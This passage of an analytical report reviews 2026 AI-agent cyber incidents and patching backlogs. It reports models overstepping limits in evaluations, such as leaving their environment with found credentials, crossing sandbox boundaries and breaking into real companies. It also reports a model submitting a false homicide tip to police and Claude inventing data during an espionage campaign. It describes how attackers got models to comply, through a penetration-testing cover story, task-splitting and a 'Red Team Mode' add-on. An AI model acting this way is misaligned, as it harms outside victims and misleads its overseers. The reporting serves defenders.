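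Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took one in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

The assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

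### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners charge for. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

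The case that drew attention involved no hacking. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through randomly chosen web pages, inventing example tasks and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not cover forms in general.

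The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The Philadelphia police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

This may be the more familiar kind of problem for a government CIO. The agent had permission to be online, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It put false information into an official system through a form that anyone could use, so network security would have had nothing to block.

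### Checking Mathew's three companies

The article by GovCIO Media & Research leaves Mathew's three companies unnamed, but the dates leave little doubt about which they were.

| Company | Public by 10 August? | Did agents break out of isolation? | Did agents communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, from 21 July | Yes | Yes, public from 5 August |
| Anthropic | Yes, three of the four incidents | No, the connection was open | No, each worked alone |
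| Meta | Yes, from 5 August | No, according to Irregular | None reported |
| Google | No, confirmed 18 September | No, the connection was open | None reported |

Mathew almost certainly meant OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Five days before the panel, Gold had described Meta as the third major AI company to disclose such a case. All three companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so the main claim is right. But the public record supports both the escape and the communication only at OpenAI.

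Anthropic reports that all its agents worked alone. The closest any of them came to contact was when Opus 4.7 found accounts on its victim's system with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there, but does not say whose. If the suspicion is right, the accounts were traces of earlier break-ins rather than messages. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board on which other agents had left instructions. None of the released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs.

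Whether the Claude models escaped depends a little on what "escape" means. OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic says its models used "an open path". Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, and Anthropic writes that the model "exited its intended environment", which could reasonably be called an escape. But the model did not have to defeat a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case "did not involve a sandbox escape".

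The confusion was common that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. On 6 August Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's message board, Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's case within a few sentences of one another. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described models making "successful efforts" to get online from several sandboxes. Mathew may also have merged the cases, or the reporter may have merged them when condensing the remarks. Anthropic published its detailed findings about its agents working alone a month after the panel, though it had already said in its July report that the path was open.

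### What the difference means for defenders

How an agent got online makes no difference to the company it breaks into. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The methods were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary precautions would have stopped some of these attacks. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the lesson of both companies' disclosures is about containment, and that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. McKerchar's employer, Sophos, sells security products, but the Anthropic and Google cases support the argument fairly well.

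Organisations that run their own agents need different safeguards against escapes and open connections. An escape like OpenAI's means that the barrier had a flaw its owners did not know about, so they need more than one barrier and an alarm that goes off when an agent starts testing them. An open connection is much easier to find, because someone can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. But an agent that uses an open connection breaks nothing, so an alarm that detects damage to the barrier will not go off. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, and nobody discovered the open connection until July.

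The open connection was also a mistake by one supplier, Irregular, that affected several leading AI companies at once. OpenAI, too, has disclosed incidents linked to Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. Anthropic relied on a contractor's word that the test network was sealed, and an agency that does the same takes the same risk.

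The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are weak evidence that agents can defeat good isolation, but better evidence of what agents will do when isolation is missing. Models that crossed an unprotected boundary might also have tried to cross a protected one. When Anthropic gave its models simulated coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried.

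Sound sandboxes may not be enough if the agents inside them share a service. OpenAI's agents found one another through a store of software packages. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents run by different people could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Green thinks this combination has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one system to the next.

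## AI agents in the hands of real attackers

No adversary directed the agents in the July break-ins, so those incidents are not evidence for or against Greenwell's claim that adversaries already use AI. They also provide little evidence about whether hackers will use agents for the major attacks that Mathew forecast. When the two men spoke, the best-documented public case of a deliberate attack using AI agents was an espionage campaign that Anthropic had described nine months earlier. By the start of December 2026, hackers were using free AI agent software against banks, companies and governments on several continents.

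Greenwell was right. Mathew's forecast has also held up fairly well, though how well depends on what counts as "major" and how much of the attack an agent has to do by itself.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be one target in six if a handful means about five.

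GTG-1002 had written software that split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and handed them to copies of Claude. The operators also tricked Claude by saying they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. The same weakness appeared in Anthropic's own tests the following year, when Claude models attacked real companies partly because they mistook them for part of an exercise.

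People chose the targets and had to approve three later steps: moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and choosing which data to take and keep. Claude did nearly everything in between. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could.

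Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest, but it does not explain how it measured this. Its two worked examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was therefore around 3–5%. This understates the operator's role, because deciding whether to break into a target such as a government agency is the most important decision in the operation.

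Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Some of the credentials it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The attackers had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking is also work, which is a reason to be careful with the 80–90% figure.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain why it blamed China, and left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could have searched for in their own records. Security researchers criticised these gaps when the report came out. In the report, Anthropic says only that it passed information to the authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, the organisations affected. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue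 of hacking campaigns, lists the operation but describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic sells the model involved, and its report ends by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. But publishing the report meant admitting that attackers had used a fairly simple cover story to get its product to break into government agencies. Other organisations have since described attacks that worked in much the same way, which makes the account easier to believe.

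Anthropic expected GTG-1002's method to spread quickly because it was built from ordinary parts. The group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, and its own software mostly connected them to Claude.

### How the method spread

Google's threat researchers recorded the change over the following year. Late in 2025, Google described the first malicious programs that used a language model while running, and called them "still nascent". In February 2026, it wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI models.

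The February wording came three months after Anthropic reported an attack run largely by agents. GTG-1002, the group behind that attack, may have been well ahead of most hackers. Google may also have been unable to see much of what attackers were doing with other companies' models.

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, which made the method available to almost anyone. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. It is also an agentic offensive framework, which is software that connects AI models to hacking tools so that the models can run the stages of an attack.

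*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Talos, the security research team at the networking company Cisco, explains how the framework works. The operator enters a target and an objective, and has relatively little to do after that. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The agents record what they find in a shared map of the target, which the framework uses to track its progress.

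ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, either a leading American model such as Claude or GPT or a cheaper alternative. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the attackers' copies that investigators have analysed mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable enough, relatively cheap, and readily comply when the operator describes the job as penetration testing.

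This makes the attacks hard to stop at the source. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but no one can cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model and runs it privately. Autumn-27 took ARTEX offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this achieved little because others had already copied and modified it. A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, also exists.

The FBI says the first malicious campaigns began no later than August, within weeks of the release. In one, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise, and through them gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the FBI published technical traces that defenders can look for.

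By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Cisco Talos counted over 700 for PentAGI, a similar framework. These counts are a poor measure of the number of attackers, because some panels presumably belong to legitimate testers and a careful criminal would keep a panel hidden.

The FBI and some of the security industry disagree slightly about how easy AI hacking frameworks are to use. The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums, says in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) that criminals are still working out how to run the frameworks. On Russian-language forums, they ask for tutors and offer to work for free to learn. Gray expects someone to start renting out ready-made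 services, as happened with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If Gray is right, the number of attackers could grow considerably even if the AI doesn't improve.

### The alerts of autumn 2026

Several governments issued warnings within about a week. The American one came on 1 December from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services. Canada's cyber agency contributed to it. CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were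 involved.

CISA and the FBI both describe the frameworks as running "super intelligence (SI) agents". They use the term for agents that run on large language models, including ones that anybody can buy or download, although it suggests something far beyond human ability.

CISA says the frameworks use the same methods as human hackers and exploit the same kinds of flaw, but let attackers go after more organisations and try more ways into each one. Most of its advice would have made sense ten years ago: install patches promptly, take unnecessary systems off the internet, require strong authentication and give each account only the access it needs. The newer advice is to watch for sudden bursts of activity and to decide before an incident who is allowed to cut off a compromised system.

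The FBI's details support this reading. The agents did especially well against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services that nobody has retired. When they tried to reach the servers that control user accounts across a victim's network, ordinary security software blocked them. They were also likely to trigger alarms, but they could finish an attack before anyone had organised a response.

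Switzerland's evidence is more precise, though the government corrected it within days. On 24 November the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the first confirmed attacks there "with the assistance of an AI agent". The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* says that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later its head, Florian Schütz, said that four of five had succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026). Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded. None caused significant disruption.

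The success rate of four out of five probably reflects which attacks get reported more than how often agents succeed. An organisation that has been broken into has good reason to call the authorities, whereas one that fends off an agent may never know that an agent was involved. The phrase "with the assistance of" also leaves open how much the agent did. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Swiss cyber chief stressed that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, and that the centre wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours.

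Italy's national cybersecurity agency gave the fullest description of agents at work. According to Otto, the attackers used an agent program from DeepSeek with an add-on called "Red Team Mode", which tells the model to treat hacking tasks as practice. The add-on supplied the kind of cover story that GTG-1002's operators had to invent for Claude. One agent assigned the tasks and reviewed the results. Five others gathered information, mapped the targets, found flaws, broke in and kept access open. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, working in parallel without human help, and sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot to get past security tools.

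Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security office, warned that cheap autonomous attacks could bring "an avalanche of new cyberattacks". Canada's government said on 30 November that it had already found agents at work and might take some public websites offline while it installed patches.

Many other US bodies reported breaches that autumn. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the federal courts, the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where Cossa works. Incident response firms, which help organisations recover from break-ins, told Reuters they had seen 30–100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier.

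Greig does not say that agents were involved in every breach on the list, and the firms' figures cover breaches of every kind, so not all of this should be put down to AI. Otto links the frameworks to the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board (the non-profit that runs university entrance tests), but gives no details of what the agents did there.

The evidence about foreign governments is stronger, and it comes closest to Greenwell's claim. Greig reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX. Amazon found that Chinese hackers used a framework called Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia. The hackers allegedly discovered a zero-day vulnerability with it. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell security services, but they reached similar conclusions from different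 sets of customers.

### How much the attackers still did themselves

On 13 November Cisco Talos wrote that it had seen frameworks automate the whole chain of an attack, but the same article predicted that these frameworks would "most likely" learn to move through a victim's network and steal data on their own. The same day, the FBI wrote that attackers were already using ARTEX to automate phases from reconnaissance to data theft. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "full automation" means different things to different people. Cisco Talos may use it to mean only the steps up to entering the network. Or agents may be able to perform the later steps, but people usually still start them.

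Google made the boldest claim three days later, saying it believes Russian-speaking hackers ran the first attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for patches to widely used software, works out the flaw from each change, writes an exploit and launches it against systems that have not yet installed the patch. The victims seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Google identified the hackers as Russian speakers from comments in their code but did not name a group or a government.

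Google's September report described an attack that was nearly as automatic. A criminal gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. According to ITPro, planning, building and running a mass theft of credentials took less than six hours.

| Case | What people chose | What people did during the attack | Who checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | The targets | Approved the break-ins, the use of stolen credentials and the data to take | People |
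| ARTEX campaigns, from August 2026 | The target and the objective | Usually little | Not reported |
| Credential theft, reported September 2026 | The goal and the agents' instructions | Not reported in detail | Not reported |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | The design of the system | Nothing, Google believes | Not reported |
| Italian cases, reported November 2026 | Not reported | Nothing once the agents were working, according to Italy | A coordinating agent |
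| Swiss cases, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In all of these cases a person appears to have wanted the attack, so they are what the first section called ordered attacks. None shows an agent deciding on its own to attack. But people now make fewer of the decisions, and make them earlier. GTG-1002's operators approved each serious step against each victim. Whoever built exploit_agent may never have picked an individual victim, because the system can attack anyone who is slow to patch. The concentration on French websites suggests somebody narrowed the search, though it could also reflect which sites ran the vulnerable software.

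Claude's unreliability was expected to hinder this. Models improved a great deal between September 2025 and November 2026, which must be part of the explanation. The kind of attack also matters. A spy who wants one ministry's files needs to know whether they are real, but a criminal who attacks thousands of websites needs only a few attempts to work and can ignore the failures. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

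Google also found that these tools make attacks faster but easier to detect. That suits thieves who don't need to stay in a network for long. An intelligence service that hopes to stay for years has more reason to keep people in charge of the risky steps, and GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The most autonomous attacks may therefore continue to come from criminals, while the attacks that most worry Mathew's agency may keep more human involvement. This is a guess from a small number of cases, and Microsoft's finding about Chinese groups and ARTEX is some evidence against it.

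### The official forecasts

On 22 June, seven weeks before the Tampa panel, the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning about the most advanced AI models. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the countries say that such models will transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NTD names the issuer as the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. This is probably an error, because that council brings together the bodies that supervise intelligence agencies, and its job is not to issue threat warnings.

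The passage NTD quotes from the warning describes what AI models will be able to do and gives no date for any attack, though headlines presented the warning as a prediction that AI-powered attacks were months away. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, took the warning to mean that breaches will happen and that organisations should prepare for them now.

The agencies' warning was timely. ARTEX appeared the following month, the first known campaigns came by August, and by November CISA was dealing with numerous incidents. If anything, the warning was late, since GTG-1002 had already used agents against about 30 organisations the previous September.

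They were less accurate about the source of the danger. The statement was about frontier models, the most capable ones, and NTD notes that discussion centred on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had withdrawn both from all users ten days earlier, after the US government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. But the attackers whose ARTEX systems investigators examined mostly used cheap Chinese models. Restricting the best American models might slow the most sophisticated attacks, but it could not have prevented most of what the FBI described in November.

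Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley commands Air Forces Cyber, the US Air Force's cyber arm. At a conference in Alabama on 26 August, he said that reconnaissance and exploit development once took months or years, and that agents now "compress those actions into minutes and seconds" (Bennet, 2026, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*).

The published cases point to hours:

- GTG-1002's agents needed one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw in Anthropic's example.
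- The fastest ARTEX intrusions that the FBI describes took just under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. Canadian officials give the same figure for attacks on cloud systems, possibly from the same incidents.
- The mass theft of credentials took just under six hours, including the time needed to build the tools.

Hensley may have been thinking of single steps, some of which do take seconds or less. The FBI found agents that took less than a second to test what a stolen cloud credential could do. The length of the whole intrusion matters more to a defender. Three hours leaves some time for a person to intervene if someone with the authority to act is watching, which may not be the case at night or over a weekend.

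Mathew's forecast is harder to score because it depends on what "major" means. Agents have now carried out most of the steps in attacks on banks, governments and infrastructure, and the South Korean and ConnectWise cases were serious by the ordinary standards of data theft. But if a major attack is one that cuts off power or disables a military network, these cases fall short. In the Swiss cases, which came closest, the attackers breached two critical infrastructure operators but caused no significant disruption.

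## Flaws found by AI and the two-year surge of patches

CISA's first advice against agent-run attacks, to install patches promptly, is hard to carry out. Evidence published since the Tampa panel supports both Cossa's forecast of at least two years of surging patches and Greenwell's complaint about downtime. AI finds flaws much faster than people can check and fix them, and there is no clear sign yet that it is running out of flaws to find. Two years seems like a reasonable guess for well-maintained systems but too short for old ones.

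Security leaders had already given estimates similar to Cossa's. In March, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, predicted a "pretty insane" period of "at least two to three years" (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant and now has an AI security company, expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

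Protecting an agency from a software flaw takes five steps. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who writes a patch. The agency then tests the patch, in case it breaks something else, and installs it on every affected machine. An attacker only has to learn of the flaw and build a working exploit before the agency finishes.

### Discovery

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271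 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join in June.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who had reasons to be enthusiastic. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, reaches different conclusions about two skills, finding flaws and building exploits.

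For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Stamos had said in a March interview that AI could not yet reliably turn flaws into exploits that beat modern protections, and that this might take another six months or a year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 11 days after the interview came out.

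Epoch had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious ones that 21 organisations had published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. People were also searching much harder than before because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise does not prove that the models had become much better at finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched.

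Mozilla's tenfold increase is some evidence on the other side, though the comparison doesn't show how much effort went into each search. Epoch thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that is good at writing exploits can check its own findings, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, also credited the model with helping experienced staff reduce false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

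Agencies have to install the patches whatever caused the surge, but the cause matters for Cossa's two-year timeline. A surge driven by spending could fade when the spending stops, but if better models drove it, each new model could start it again. Stamos expects the latter, with each generation of models finding perhaps hundreds of new flaws in the same basic software.

### Checking and reporting

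Alongside the partners' work, Anthropic has searched open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
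| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The biggest drop is at the second row, where people take over from the models. A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report that a maintainer can use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 5,008 had been reviewed by 26 August, so the firms reviewed about 20 a day over the next ten weeks. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the number of possible flaws at 26,153 in early September, and the models added more than 200 a day from then until November.

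In November, about 28,000 findings had still not been reviewed or reported to a maintainer. At 20 a day, the firms would need almost four years to check them, even if the models found nothing more. This queue alone could outlast Cossa's two years, although Anthropic could hire more reviewers and many of the findings are probably minor.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had already begun sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who wanted them, and these make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

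This clears Anthropic's queue partly by moving the work to maintainers. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the curl project has published, it rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing closely and critically.

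Curl's rejection rate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers findings that professionals reviewed, giving priority to the most serious, and it counts real bugs even if maintainers will never fix them. The curl reports had no such review, and curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so few real flaws are left to find. Neither rate is a reliable estimate for the thousands of unreviewed findings.

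### Writing the patch

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck gives a much lower count of 217 fixes and calls the results "damning". It took that number from Anthropic's ledger, a separate record that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably more accurate, because it includes every fix that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still unpatched.

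In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers just those 75 and would be higher if it included the harder cases. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies that own the code move much faster. Business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports on the company's work on its own systems. "Security issues" may include many minor problems, so the 18,000 figure isn't directly comparable with 629. But companies can order their engineers to put a fix ahead of other work, which nobody can do with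 volunteers.

For Greenwell's staff, fast patching by software companies is both the solution and the problem, because each patch creates work for whoever runs the product. One release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected its own releases to "continue trending larger for some time".

By 9 November VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new entries for 2026 in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. That is about 300 a day, although any one agency has to patch only the products it runs, a fraction of those affected. VulnCheck could credit 442 of the entries, or 0.5%, to Anthropic. This suggests that Glasswing is a small part of the surge, but the count understates its part because it includes only flaws credited to Anthropic itself. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product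 may well publish it under its own name.

### Testing and installing

Greenwell's complaint applies to installing patches. Shrader reports that another panel in Tampa described a tendency to keep systems running rather than patch them. The habit is understandable, because patching means a certain and visible outage, while an attack might never come.

The habit was already widespread before Mythos Preview. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability-tracking tools, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported in October that the credit-rating firm Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

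Three months is now far too long to wait before installing a patch, because a patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and the exploit_agent system that Google described automates the step from patch to attack. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within six days of the October fixes. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 27 October CISA told agencies to deal with the flaws by 29 October. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

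Unannounced flaws are also less likely to stay secret. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, on the assumption that nobody else will find it in the meantime. Anthropic no longer believes that. VulnCheck found that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Some of these may be clerical, but Anthropic confirms that different people and models are increasingly finding the same bugs, so attackers could also find them before they are fixed.

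Anthropic has therefore shortened its deadlines. From 1 January 2027 makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, instead of 45. It will negotiate longer periods where a quick fix is impossible, as with some critical infrastructure. Shorter deadlines put useful pressure on makers, but they also give organisations less time to install patches before the details are public. An organisation that needs three months to install a patch would still need another two when the details came out.

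#### The federal deadlines

The US government shortened its own deadlines in June. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon CIO, had warned a few weeks earlier that traditional patching timelines might no longer be enough, according to Jamison (2026), in *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity*. On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets the deadline for each flaw by asking four questions:

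- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control would a successful attacker gain?

In the most serious cases, agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026, for Reuters). If the answers to all four questions are bad, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to the news site CyberScoop. Agencies have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix other flaws, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026, on a Taiwanese technology site). Under the old rules, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

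Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its suppliers.

The directive binds only civilian agencies, so it doesn't cover the military and intelligence networks that most of the Tampa speakers run. It would suit those networks poorly anyway. An office that cannot patch a public website in three days can switch it off for a while, but if DISA switched off a system that commanders depend on, it would cause roughly the disruption an attacker would want.

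### How a backlog lasts two years

A one-year surge in flaws can take two years to fix. Suppose an agency normally has to fix 100 flaws a month and has enough staff to fix 200. If AI tools push the number up to 300 a month for a year, the agency falls behind by 100 a month and ends the year with 1,200 unfixed. In the second year, new flaws drop back to 100 a month, so the agency can also fix 100 old ones a month and needs the whole year to catch up.

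The result depends heavily on capacity:

| Flaws fixed per month | Unfixed after one year | Further time to clear them | Total length of the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | Never clears | No end |
| 150 | 1,800 | 36 months | 4 years |
| 200 | 1,200 | 12 months | 2 years |
| 250 | 600 | 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 300 | 0 | None | 1 year |

Raising capacity by a quarter, from 200 to 250, halves the backlog and cuts the clearing time by two-thirds, because the extra capacity slows the backlog's growth and then clears it faster. Losing a quarter of capacity has the opposite effects and makes the surge last four years. This is a good argument for Greenwell's request that products be able to take patches while they run. If an agency can install patches only during a few planned outages, those outages limit its capacity however many staff it has.

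The example also assumes that arrivals fall after a year, which is the weakest part of any forecast like Cossa's. If they fell only to 200, an agency with a capacity of 200 would never clear its backlog of 1,200 flaws. If the heavy period lasted two years, the backlog would reach 2,400 and the whole surge would last four years. Arrivals hadn't fallen by November 2026, at least at the start of the process, where Anthropic's models were still finding flaws far faster than the firms could review them.

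The order in which agencies fix flaws also matters. If an agency has 1,200 unfixed flaws and always fixes the oldest first, it will take six months to reach a new one. But if only 30 of each month's 300 new flaws are urgent, it can fix those immediately and let the rest wait. CISA's directive follows this logic and explicitly allows agencies to put off low-risk flaws.

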